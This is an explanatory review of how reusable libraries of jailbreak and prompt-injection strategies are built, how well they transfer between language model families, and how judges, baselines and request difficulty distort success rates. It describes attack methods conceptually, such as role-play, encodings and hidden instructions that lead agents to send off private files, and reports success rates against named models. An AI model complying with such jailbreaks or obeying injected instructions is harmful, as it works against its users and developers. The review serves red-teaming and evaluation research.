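# What reusable attack libraries reveal about shared weaknesses across language model families

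## Attack libraries and case-based reasoning: the basic ideas

An attack library is a collection of past attacks on AI language models, or of strategies for attacking them, that a program searches and reuses for each new attempt. Most people who build these libraries do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults before malicious attackers do. Since 2024, several groups have reported that a library built against one model also works against models from other companies, and some have concluded that the models share a weakness. The method of keeping solved problems and adapting their solutions to new ones is much older than language models. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a branch of AI that dates from the early 1980s, spent decades studying when an old solution fits a new problem and how a memory can grow until searching it takes more time than it saves (the utility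 problem).

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and test runs

Developers train language models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks because the attacker is the person using the model. Broad categories of jailbreak include role-play and putting the request into an unusual encoding.

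Prompt injection targets a different kind of system, the AI agent, which is a model that acts for a user with tools such as a browser or a mailbox. Agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in that text to make the agent act against its user's wishes, for instance by sending off private files. NIST attributes the problem to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, also counts chat messages in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions as prompt injections. Below, the term covers only instructions hidden in text the agent reads.

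An automated test of either sort usually uses three models: an attacker that writes the attacks, a target that receives them, and a judge that decides whether each one succeeded. The judge may instead be a simple classifier or a person.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to give away the ending of a detective novel. A tester draws up 20 requests, each for the ending of a different book. The attacker model writes a message meant to draw out the first ending, the target replies, and the judge compares the reply with the real ending and marks a success or a failure. After a failure, the attacker model reads the reply and tries again, making up to five attempts per book. The attack success rate is the share of test requests on which an attack succeeds, within a stated number of tries and according to a stated judge. If the target gives away 4 endings on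 the first try and 11 by the fifth, the rate is 20% within one try and 55% within five.

Both figures are correct, but they measure different things and should not be compared directly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how often published work makes such comparisons. If a single try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at only 1% and K at 392, that probability is 98%. The number 392 is from a real comparison on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, in which one method sampled 392 answers per request and scored 89%, while its rival sampled one and scored 31%. In their own experiment on the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times at a high randomness setting, without any jailbreak, and 83% of the requests succeeded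 at least once.

The judge is a further source of error, and a troublesome one for anybody who compares models from different developers. If α is the true success rate, the rate one should expect to observe is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues work through, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the observed rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge's mistakes lean in different directions. This happens in practice. They cite an earlier report that Claude 2.1, another model from 2023, had a safe way of responding that two judges often mistook for a harmful one.

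Sampling error is another problem. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a warning from the statistical literature that small evaluations give wide confidence intervals and unreliable comparisons. In the detective-novel test, for example, 11 successes out of 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 34% to 74% for the true success rate.

A model family is one developer's line of models, which share much of their data and training method. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 belong to one family, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash belong to two others. An attack or library transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one it was developed against. Transfer within a family is less surprising than transfer between families. *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which covers 15 target models, reports that attacks chosen using a family's smaller models transfer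 quite effectively to its larger ones.

### What sets a library apart

Designers of attack libraries differ about what each entry should hold. In *PLAGUE* (2025), an entry holds a strategy's name, its definition and an example of an attack that used it. *RedCoder* (2025) pairs a failed conversation with the successful one that came next and stores a summary of what changed between them. *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) keeps a fuller record that includes examples, the earlier entries from which the entry was derived, and performance statistics, which the system uses to decide whether later searches can still retrieve the entry. In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, a survey of AI agents' libraries of reusable procedures, Li (2026) says a library needs both a collection and some mechanism for retrieving or combining its contents. Li calls a library dynamic if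 its contents or organisation can change as evidence comes in.

A library differs from a fixed list of test prompts because it has a retrieval mechanism. With a fixed list, every model gets the same wording, whatever it replied last time. This makes models easy to compare, but the list becomes less useful over time. Wallace and colleagues point out that attack datasets are limited in size, so a model trained on one can quickly learn to resist its particular patterns while remaining vulnerable to an attacker who adapts. Experimenters often freeze a library before a test so that no information from the test requests enters it, but even then the attacker model writes new text from the entries it retrieves.

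Other attack methods adapt during a request but carry nothing over to the next. In PAIR, a well-known example from 2023, an attacker model rewrites its prompt after each failure but starts from scratch with each new request. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) reports that PAIR's success rate rose from 14% to 52% when it received the three most relevant strategies from a library of prompt injections, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the attacker model and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, as the target. The library lift is the difference between the success rates with and without a library, for the same attacker, target, requests and number of tries. In this case it is 38 percentage points.

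*S1-Evo* (2026) helps show how much of a library's benefit comes from general knowledge. It compares attacks on a single target model with no library, a library built on a different benchmark, and a library built on the test benchmark. The success rates were 51%, 57% and 65% on WildGuardTest, and 39%, 50% and 65% on R-Judge. The attacker model wrote about as much text in each condition, so a longer search is unlikely to explain the gains. On both benchmarks, the library built on a different benchmark gave less than half the improvement of the one built on the test benchmark. Because there was only one target, the result concerns transfer between kinds of request, not between models.

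An attacker model can also store what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Wallace and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-Red this way, using reinforcement learning against a varied population of defender models that were learning at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed in a valid way, for example by obeying an injected instruction, and the defender earned one for resisting and finishing its original task. GPT-Red now finds working attacks on all the earlier models in the GPT-5 series, and in one set of scenarios it found more than human red-teamers did.

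Aha's *The Omnipresence of Case-Based Reasoning in Science and Application* distinguishes "lazy" methods, which store raw cases and process them when a question arrives, from "eager" methods, which compile the cases into an abstraction beforehand and discard the originals. An attack library is lazy, while GPT-Red is eager. Lazy methods do more work per question, but they let a researcher trace each answer to its precedent. This is a considerable advantage for learning about the target models as well as breaking them. An experimenter can delete one entry, or give the whole library to a different attacker model, and measure again, which is impossible with a strategy spread over GPT-Red's weights. Actual systems mix the two types. GPT-Red also searches afresh on each task by querying its target, and any attacker model that reads from a library brings substantial knowledge of its own.

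### The case-based reasoning cycle

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Watson and Marir trace the field to 1977 work by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson, who proposed that people store general knowledge of situations as scripts, such as the usual order of events in a restaurant. Experiments then showed that people mix up events with similar scripts, and may recall a scene from the dentist's waiting room as one from the doctor's. In 1982, Schank published a theory of memory in which reminders of particular earlier episodes guide both understanding and problem solving. Janet Kolodner, in Schank's group at Yale, built the first case-based system, CYRUS, on that theory in 1983. It answered questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Later systems applied the approach to cooking, heart failure and legal argument.

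*Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) gave the field its standard description. In one of its examples, a new patient reminds a physician of another seen two weeks earlier. If the two share important symptoms, the physician can start from the earlier diagnosis and treatment. A stored case typically holds a problem, its solution and the outcome. The paper divides the use of cases into four steps (retrieve, reuse, revise and retain), and each has a counterpart in an attack library.

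| Step | In case-based reasoning | In an attack library |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Find the stored cases most like the new problem | Match the new request, or the target's last reply, against the entries |
| Reuse | Carry the old solution over to the new problem | The attacker model writes an attack from the retrieved strategy |
| Revise | Test the solution and repair it if it fails | The target answers, the judge gives a verdict, and the attacker model rewrites |
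| Retain | Store whatever is likely to help later | Add a new entry, or update the record of an old one |

A retrieval key is the information a system uses to index its entries and match them to a new situation. *PLAGUE* uses the attacker's goal as its key. The system turns the goal into a vector of numbers, compares it with the vectors of stored goals, and picks a strategy at random if fewer than two are close enough. A poor key matches situations by irrelevant features, like a physician who compares patients by their hair.

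*Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents* (Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli, 2025) gives a simple rule for retention, under which a system adds a new case c to its library L only if U(c, L) ≥ δ. Here U estimates how much the case would add to the existing library, and δ is a threshold. A successful attack that repeats a stored one would fail that test. Aha makes the evaluation of outcomes a separate step called review, which suits attack libraries fairly well because a separate judge evaluates the attacks. If the judge mistakes a failed attack for a success, it inflates that result and also adds a worthless entry to the library, where later attempts will find it.

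Wang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Stand on The Shoulders of Giants*, name case-based reasoning as the inspiration for their attack library, JailExpert, while Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDAN-Turbo*, describe much the same structure as a lifelong learning agent. The design of *RedCoder* rests on the idea that strategies which worked before will probably work again in similar situations. This is nearly the founding assumption of case-based reasoning, that similar problems have similar solutions. López de Mántaras, McSherry and colleagues write in *Retrieval, reuse, revision, and retention in case-based reasoning* that the assumption holds on average in simple settings and has empirical support in many real ones. They add that several researchers doubt a common corollary, that the most similar case is also the easiest to adapt.

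### From a working library to a claim about models

An attack library complicates that assumption because its "problem" has two parts, the request and the target model. The old reasoning applies with little change when a library works for new requests on the same target, but when it works on new targets, people tend to draw a conclusion about the targets. *SIR* (2026), a study of prompt injection against computer-use agents, is an example. One of its strategies came solely from failures of Claude Opus 4.6 and also raised the success rate on a model outside the Claude family. *SIR* reasonably takes this as evidence that the strategies are transferable. It then goes further, cautiously suggesting that one strategy exploits a defence that does not depend on a model's architecture.

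Case-based reasoning assumes that similar problems have similar solutions. Inferring that two models share a weakness because the same attack library works on both reverses this assumption, and the reverse does not follow. Rest, for example, helps patients with many different illnesses. Likewise, a strategy may work on two models that fail for unrelated reasons, or the attacker model may be skilled enough to succeed on both with little help from the library. A library's success on many models can still be the first clue to a shared weakness, but it does not prove that one exists.

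## What it means for models to share a weakness

A weakness is a property of a model that lets some class of attacks succeed. Two models share a weakness if the same property explains the failures of both. The most practical test is to find and remove the cause of an attack's success on model A, then check whether the same kind of change also protects model B.

The argument from a reusable library to a shared weakness has five premises, and any of them may be false.

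1. The library's entries come from attacks on model A. This is false if the builders started from published strategies, or if the attacker model mostly wrote down what it already knew. It is also false if the builders tried several libraries on model B and kept the one that did best. The *SIR* strategy that came solely from failures of Claude Opus 4.6 meets this condition.
2. Attacks that use the library succeed on model B. This is false if people read B's replies and find that the judge was wrong.
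3. The attacks succeed because of the library. This is false if the same attacker does equally well without it, or if B answers the same requests when a user simply asks.
4. The same flaw is at work in both models. This is false if A and B give in to different entries, or if a repair that works on A does nothing for B.
5. The developers trained A and B independently. This is false if one model learned from the other's outputs, or if both learned the flaw from a common source.

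Models A and B can share a weakness even if their training was not independent. Independence matters when people want to conclude, as they often do, that the weakness comes from how developers make language models in general, so untested models probably have it too.

### When two flaws count as the same

Even in ordinary software, where anyone can read the code, it is hard to tell whether two failures have the same cause. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve language models write programs for 224 contest problems and then inspected about 650 of the faulty programs by hand. For one problem, 34 faulty programs failed the tests in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs had the same fault, relying on totals such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on how its values were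 arranged. Distinct faults can also produce identical test results. A list of which attacks beat which models is therefore weak evidence about causes, and a model's weights are much harder to read than code.

Whether a defence transfers between models gives some evidence of whether they share a weakness. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) compared 82 models from 24 providers by the similarity of their responses to a common set of prompts. They then optimised defences, in the form of text added to a model's context, on some of the models and transferred them to others. Borrowing a defence from the model that behaved most similarly worked 4.1% better than borrowing one from a model by the same provider, and three source models were enough to cover the whole population.

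This fits the idea that models that behave similarly have similar flaws, but a defence that makes any model more cautious would also transfer. Helm and colleagues also found that responses to harmless prompts predicted a model's attack success rate about as well as responses to a typical category of harmful ones. They take this as a sign that their method captures a model's general posture more than its vulnerability to any particular kind of request. Two models that are about equally easy to attack overall can still be vulnerable to different attacks.

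### Four explanations for one result

If a paper reports that a library built on model A also beats model B, the two models may share a flaw with a single cause, such as a mistake both picked up from the same training data. Similar flaws may also have arisen separately in each model. Software engineers have known that this can happen since 1986, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that different people had written independently from one specification and found that they often failed on the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues attribute these shared failures to ambiguous passages that the programmers read in the same way and to similar design choices.

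The models may also have different flaws. A capable attacker model can try many approaches from a library of 50 strategies. If role-play works on model A and unusual encodings work on model B, the library succeeds on both even though no single strategy does. Finally, the result may be an artefact of the judge or the requests. Each of the four cases produces different evidence.

| Explanation | What a tester should find |
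|---|---|
| One flaw with a common cause | The same entries work on both models, but less well on models that lack the common source |
| Similar flaws that arose separately | The same entries work on both models, and also on models with no common source |
| Different flaws, found afresh by a flexible attacker | Different entries work on each model, or the attacker does nearly as well without the library |
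| An artefact of the judge or the requests | Successes disappear when people read the replies, or plain requests succeed just as often |

Measurement artefacts deserve more suspicion than they usually get. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would score 50%, one well-known judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's. These figures understate how accurate judges are in general, because the sample included only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals. But attack success rates are calculated by counting flagged responses, so this is the right group to check. In one comparison, the attack with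 the highest reported success rate had the lowest after a correction for false positives.

Adding more judges helps less than expected because judges tend to make the same mistakes. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. Judges also favour models like themselves. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to grade other models' exam answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A weakness shared by the judges can therefore be mistaken for one shared by the models they grade.

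The requests used to test an attack library can also mislead, because any library will appear to transfer between models if the requests aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Without any jailbreak, the reported success rate on this set was 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% for Vicuna 7B, both models from 2023. One of the requests asks how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activities, they found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy the set was meant to represent.

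### Isolating what the library adds

Library lift, the gain in success rate when the attacker model has a library, is a starting point for testing whether the library's entries are useful, but a positive lift is not enough to show that they are. Any extra text in the attacker model's prompt may change what it writes, perhaps just by making its attempts more varied. A better experiment on model B has four conditions: no library, irrelevant text of the same length, a library built on model A, and a library built on model B. The irrelevant text should be formatted like a library, for instance as a collection of procedures for an unrelated task.

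In a version of the detective novel test with 200 novels and five tries for each, the attacker might get 30% of the endings out of model B with no library, 33% with irrelevant text, 48% with the library built on A and 54% with the library built on B. The lift of A's library is then 18 percentage points. Three of those points come from having extra text, which leaves 15 for the contents of the entries. The contents of B's own library add 21 points, so about 70% of what the attacker could gain from earlier attacks on B was also available from attacks on A. This ratio is more informative about what the models have in common than the 48% success rate. If the rate without a library had been 46%, B would be just as vulnerable, but A's library would have added only 2 points.

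With 200 requests, the six-point gap between the two libraries could easily be due to chance. A tester would need more requests, or several libraries built on each model, before concluding that model B has flaws that model A lacks. *S1-Evo* used a similar design to compare kinds of request. A tester could adapt it to compare models by replacing its second benchmark with a second target model.

The condition without a library must get its full number of tries. In a comparison of 17 jailbreak methods, with about 50 tries each, the best method scored 88% on Llama 2 7B Chat and most of the others scored less than 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on the same model just by repeating plain requests. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but plain repetition is evidently a strong baseline. Beating a single plain request is therefore weak evidence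 that a library helps.

A library built against model A may make attacks on model B much more successful without showing that the models share a flaw. Its entries may describe something specific about A, or they may be general advice on persuasion that would help against almost any model. The tester can check by removing one entry at a time and running both models again. If removing an entry lowers the success rate on both models, and for the same requests, the case for a common flaw becomes much stronger.

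### Counting joint failures

Success rates are averages, so two models with similar rates may fail on entirely different requests. To see whether failures coincide, a tester compares the number of joint failures with the number expected if the models failed independently. If model A fails on F_A of T requests and model B fails on F_B, that expected number is F_A × F_B / T.

Suppose model A fails on 40 of 100 requests and model B on 30. If they failed independently, we would expect 40 × 30 / 100 = 12 joint failures, but the tester counts 24. This looks like strong evidence for a shared weakness. Now suppose 50 of the requests are easy for an attacker, perhaps because they are only mildly objectionable, and the other 50 are hard. The tester can then calculate the expected number of joint failures within each group.

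| Requests | A fails | B fails | Expected joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 easy | 35 | 26 | 35 × 26 / 50 = 18.2 |
| 50 hard | 5 | 4 | 5 × 4 / 50 = 0.4 |
| Total | 40 | 30 | 18.6 |

The excess over independence drops from 12 to 5.4, so more than half of it was due to the difficulty of the requests. The rest is still too large to attribute to chance. By the formula for random variation that Nogueira and colleagues use, the original excess was 5.3 standard deviations and the remaining excess is 3.1. However, a split into two groups is crude, and a finer split might remove more of the excess.

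Adjusting for difficulty might also remove too much. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, prove that a sufficiently detailed description of the items can explain away any pattern of agreement between models. In practice, researchers usually estimate difficulty from the models' own results, which can hide a shared flaw. If every model in a test has a flaw that makes it give in to requests that suit role-play, those requests will count as easy, and the flaw will disappear from the excess agreement. Jo and colleagues demonstrate this with 40 random forests, a simple type of prediction model, trained to guess people's incomes. The forests seemed to make independent errors when analysed alone, but the correlation among them became visible when other types of model joined the analysis. The same thing happened when they analysed OpenAI's language models alone and then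 added other companies' models.

A tester who wants to count joint failures should include models that are as different as possible, or get difficulty ratings from an independent source, such as people who have not seen the results.

### Correlated errors on ordinary tasks

Most of the research on whether language models fail together concerns exam questions and similar tasks, which are much easier to score than jailbreaks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would give about 13% and 33%. This baseline is too low, though, because some wrong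 answers are more plausible than others, and models with nothing else in common may choose the same one for that reason.

Goel and colleagues adjust for accuracy instead. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% of questions by chance alone. The adjusted score is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

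which is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Their own version also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models, the more similar their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same trend.

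The two 2025 studies seem to conflict with a reanalysis of similar leaderboard data by Jo and colleagues, who used a baseline that gives each item its own difficulty. Much of the excess correlation vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Goel and colleagues, however, saw only a slight increase in similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important confounder. The findings may both be right, because difficulty could account for much of the overall correlation without explaining why it rises with accuracy. Jo and colleagues also do not conclude that the models are independent. Among 451 mostly open-weight models, they found two clusters that matched the models' developers and training pipelines better than subject specialisation.

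Question difficulty is a larger problem in *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), which gave 568 forecasting questions to three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the study defines error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if all they shared was not knowing the answers. We therefore cannot tell from the 0.77 correlation how much the models have in common beyond finding the same questions hard.

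The most recent of these studies, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), tests whether models' writing can predict which of them will fail together. It uses answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models by 20 providers, including GPT-5.6. For each pair of models, Tieman and Markou measured how much better a compression program did on two answers together than on each separately, after allowing for length and the mix of characters. Pairs whose answers had less structure in common also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. After controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average correlation between difference in structure and shared wrong answers was −0.22 (95% interval −0.31 to −0.12). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly different from zero on only four.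 This modest relationship suggests that how a model writes on harmless topics carries some information about where it goes wrong.

Models' programming failures also coincide more often than they would if they were independent. Nogueira and colleagues compared pairs of programs and found that joint failures exceeded the expected number by an average of 2.0 standard deviations on standard tests and 3.4 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. The excess was statistically significant for about two thirds of the pairs on the standard tests. Unlike the other two studies, theirs found that the stronger models had more distinctive failures than the weaker ones, whose failures resembled each other. The difference may be partly because Nogueira and colleagues count programs that fail the same test, whereas Kim and colleagues count identical wrong answers. It is too early to conclude that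 models generally become more similar as they improve.

None of these tasks involves an attacker. Competing companies may draw their models' general knowledge from the same sources but design their own safety training, so correlated exam errors do not establish that refusal failures are also correlated. But the exam errors make it unwise to assume that models from different companies fail independently.

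### What "independently trained" would mean

Two models are strictly independent if neither model's training influenced the other and no common source influenced both. Probably no two widely used language models meet this definition, because developers all train on large portions of the public web. Spiro names this overlap as a possible cause of correlated errors, and Tieman and Markou suspect a convergence in training data, architectures and pipelines, but neither study tested these explanations.

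Knowing who developed two models tells you little about how much they have in common. Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 6.6 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2.2 on the other. One of the closest pairs was Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. They gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

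One model can also learn from another's outputs, a process called distillation. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, trained models on the answers that a teacher model from another family gave to harmless instructions. Jailbreaks developed on the newly trained models then transferred better to the teacher. Because this was an experiment, it shows that distillation can cause transfer between families, even when the training data contain none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. Distillation can also happen unintentionally, since a lot of text on the web now comes from language models and later models train on it.

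Similar safety methods may be another common cause. Many developers fine-tune their models on human preferences and aim for a similar mix of helpfulness and refusal. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and similar mistakes in models that had been through instruction tuning, the stage at which developers teach a model to follow requests. This is consistent with the idea that later training makes models more alike, but does not prove it. Goel and colleagues also suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models more diverse.

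Published attacks create a less obvious dependence. If two companies train their models to resist the same well-known jailbreaks, both models may be left with the same gaps. The attacker model was probably trained on descriptions of those jailbreaks too, and may put them into a library that is supposed to record discoveries about model A. A similar leak affected the forecasting study, where Spiro flagged 27% of the questions because the models had probably seen the outcomes in training. For attack libraries, a partial remedy is to check whether strategies still transfer when they differ from anything published before the attacker and the targets were trained.

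Models can be more or less independent of each other, so a tester can compare pairs with different amounts of shared history. If an attack library transfers well between a model and its distilled copy but poorly between models with little in common, the weakness most likely comes from shared history. If it transfers equally well between both pairs, developers may tend to introduce the weakness independently, for instance because models trained separately come to represent their inputs in similar ways.

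## Library transfer between chat models

AutoDAN-Turbo (2024) and JailExpert (2025) test most explicitly whether an attack library built on one chat model works on others. AutoDAN-Turbo has an attacker model find strategies by trial and error, while JailExpert collects attacks that other researchers had already published. Their target models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since moved on to newer ones, so the success rates are now only of historical interest. But researchers still use the same experimental designs and often draw the same conclusions from them.

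### The AutoDAN-Turbo transfer table

AutoDAN-Turbo creates a library entry by comparing two attacks on the same request, one of which scored higher. A scoring model rates the target's replies from 1 to 10, and a summariser model describes what the better attack did differently. The entry contains the strategy's name, a one-sentence definition and the better prompt as an example. Liu and colleagues index it by the reply the weaker attack received, so the system retrieves it when a target refuses in a similar way.

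They describe this as discovering strategies from scratch. The library does start empty, but the summariser's instructions list about 40 known persuasion techniques that it may use as names. Some entries may therefore record the attacker's and summariser's prior knowledge of persuasion and nothing new about the target.

To test transfer, Liu and colleagues built a library of 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B as both attacker and target. They then froze the library and tried it with seven attackers on seven targets. The attacker had up to 150 tries at each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark whose classifier served as the judge. The table below gives the success rates (%) for two of the attackers. For comparison, it includes TAP, which like PAIR refines its prompts by trial and error without a library, and a larger library that Llama-3-70B built for itself.

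| Target | TAP, no library | 21 strategies, Llama-2-7B attacker | 21 strategies, Llama-3-70B attacker | 56 strategies, Llama-3-70B attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B (source) | 8.3 | 27.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.2 | 31.8 | 31.9 | 35.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 8.4 | 33.4 | 41.2 | 47.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 22.2 | 39.2 | 57.0 | 62.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 24.4 | 41.3 | 58.8 | 67.2 |
| Gemma-7B | 36.3 | 41.4 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
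| Gemini Pro | 57.4 | 48.0 | 64.4 | 64.0 |

With its original attacker, the library did better on all six unseen models than on Llama-2-7B, its source, probably because the other models were more fragile. If its entries described weaknesses specific to Llama-2-7B, we would expect the opposite. The seven targets also fall in almost the same order of vulnerability under TAP, which learned nothing from Llama-2-7B. In another of the paper's comparisons, plain requests without any jailbreak succeeded 18% of the time on Gemini Pro and 0.8% on Llama-2-7B. The library's 48% on Gemini Pro therefore reflects that model's fragility at least as much as the library's effectiveness.

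The attacker matters just as much. With Llama-2-7B attacking, success was 12 points higher on Llama-3-8B than on the source model. Replacing the attacker with Llama-3-70B, while keeping the target and the 21 strategies the same, added another 18 points. On Llama-2-13B, the same replacement made no difference. The experiment varies the attacker and the target, which both matter a great deal, but it doesn't vary the library entries, which the argument for a shared weakness depends on.

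The table's last column changes the library's entries, with little effect. Llama-3-70B did only 3.6 points better on average with its own 56 strategies than with the 21 borrowed ones. The 21 strategies may already contain most of what is useful against these models, or Llama-3-70B may be persuasive enough to do about as well with any strategies, or with none. Liu and colleagues also let the borrowed library keep learning from the new targets, which added between 0.8 and 4.9 points for the six attackers other than Llama-2-7B. These gains fit both explanations.

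### The missing control

A run without the library, using the same attacker, targets and number of tries, would distinguish between the two explanations. Liu and colleagues did not report one, so nobody can calculate the library lift for any cell of the table. Their appendices contain only one ablation (a test that removes or changes one component), in which the scoring model ranks replies instead of giving them numerical scores.

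The paper allows a rough comparison for one attacker, Gemma-7B. While the system was still learning, Gemma-7B succeeded on 19.6% of requests to Gemini Pro within ten tries. With the finished library, it succeeded on 66.3%, and the successes took 2.8 tries on average. With an average that low, more than 80% of the successes must have come within ten tries. The success rate within ten tries was therefore at least 54%, which suggests that the finished library helped a lot.

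The system had already practised on the same 400 requests, and its library entries include example prompts, so its success could partly reflect familiarity with those requests. Liu and colleagues checked for this by trying requests from other datasets, where success rates fell by less than 4%. That is reassuring, although the other requests may have been easier. On the first try at each request, the attacker has no reply to match against the library, so it works without any strategy. Counting first-try successes separately would have given a crude baseline from data the experiment had already produced.

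Other studies have compared attacks with and without a library. *Agent Against Agent*, a study of prompt injection, found that using a library added 38 points with one attacker. *Genesis* (2025), a study of web agents, found that libraries built with one model worked better than no library in nearly all tests on another model.

The closest result for chat models comes from *ASTRA* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a system that stores failures and near misses as well as successes. With ten tries per request and GPT-4o as the judge, it averaged an 80.6% success rate over eight models from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 36% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 98.5% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Without the library, the average fell to 58.6%. The 22-point lift is substantial, but the attacker achieved nearly three quarters of its success rate unaided. The library also started empty and grew during the attacks, so the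 lift measures the value of remembering earlier attacks, not whether entries from one target help with another.

### Claude models and newer targets

In the comparison that included plain requests, AutoDAN-Turbo averaged 76% over 29 models, with Gemma-7B as the attacker. On three Claude models from 2023, it succeeded only 14.5% of the time on Claude 1, 3.0% on Claude 2 and 1.6% on Claude 2.1. Plain requests succeeded 5.0%, 2.0% and 2.0% of the time on the same models, so on Claude 2.1 a full library and up to 150 tries worked no better than a plain request. A rate of 1.6% is about six requests out of 400, few enough that the judge's mistakes could account for all of them.

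Liu and colleagues released their library, so others have been able to try it on later models. Liu and Xiao (2025), in *AutoDAN-Reasoning*, gave it to a stronger attacker, DeepSeek-R1. The attack success rates were 67.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, 68.9% on Llama-3.1-70B and 21.2% on OpenAI's o4-mini. They then kept the library fixed and had the attacker write eight prompts at each step instead of one, keeping the best. The rates rose to 79.4%, 82.0% and 26.1%. Searching for good combinations of strategies raised them further, to 81.3%, 84.5% and 33.7%. Since the library gained no new entries, the effect of more search can easily be mistaken for that of a better library. Liu and Xiao also did not test DeepSeek-R1 without the library, so their results do not show how much the library contributed.

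In *AutoRISE*, a Microsoft team (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) tested the library on 11 targets, including newer models. Success rates were 35% on GPT-4.1, 26% on DeepSeek-V3.2, 14% on Grok 4, 11% on o4-mini and 0% on both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The test allowed only two rounds per request instead of 150, and AutoDAN-Turbo does not use its library in the first round, so the entries had just one chance to help with each request. The seven older sets of prompts in the comparison also did poorly on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, with none exceeding 1.4% on either model. The result establishes that the library does not quickly break these two models, but not whether it could do so with more rounds.

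### JailExpert and its borrowed attacks

JailExpert's entries come from four published attack methods. ReNeLLM rewrites requests and places them in invented scenarios, CodeChameleon encrypts them, GPTFuzzer varies existing templates at random, and Jailbroken is a mixed set of simpler changes. Wang and colleagues ran all four against seven models and kept the successful attacks, which gave 163 to 328 entries per model.

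Each JailExpert entry contains the original request, the complete jailbreak prompt, the pattern used to turn the request into the prompt, and the entry's success and failure counts. These counts correspond to the outcome in a traditional case. When several entries suit a new request, JailExpert ranks those with better records higher, and it updates the counts as it runs.

The transfer test excluded all experience with the target model and used library entries from only one other model. None of the 110 test requests had been used to build the library. GPT-4 Turbo judged the replies and counted only those it gave the maximum score for harmfulness.

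| Source of the entries | Llama-2-13B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 94% | 89% | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99% | 89% | 100% |
| The target itself | 91% | 96% | 100% |

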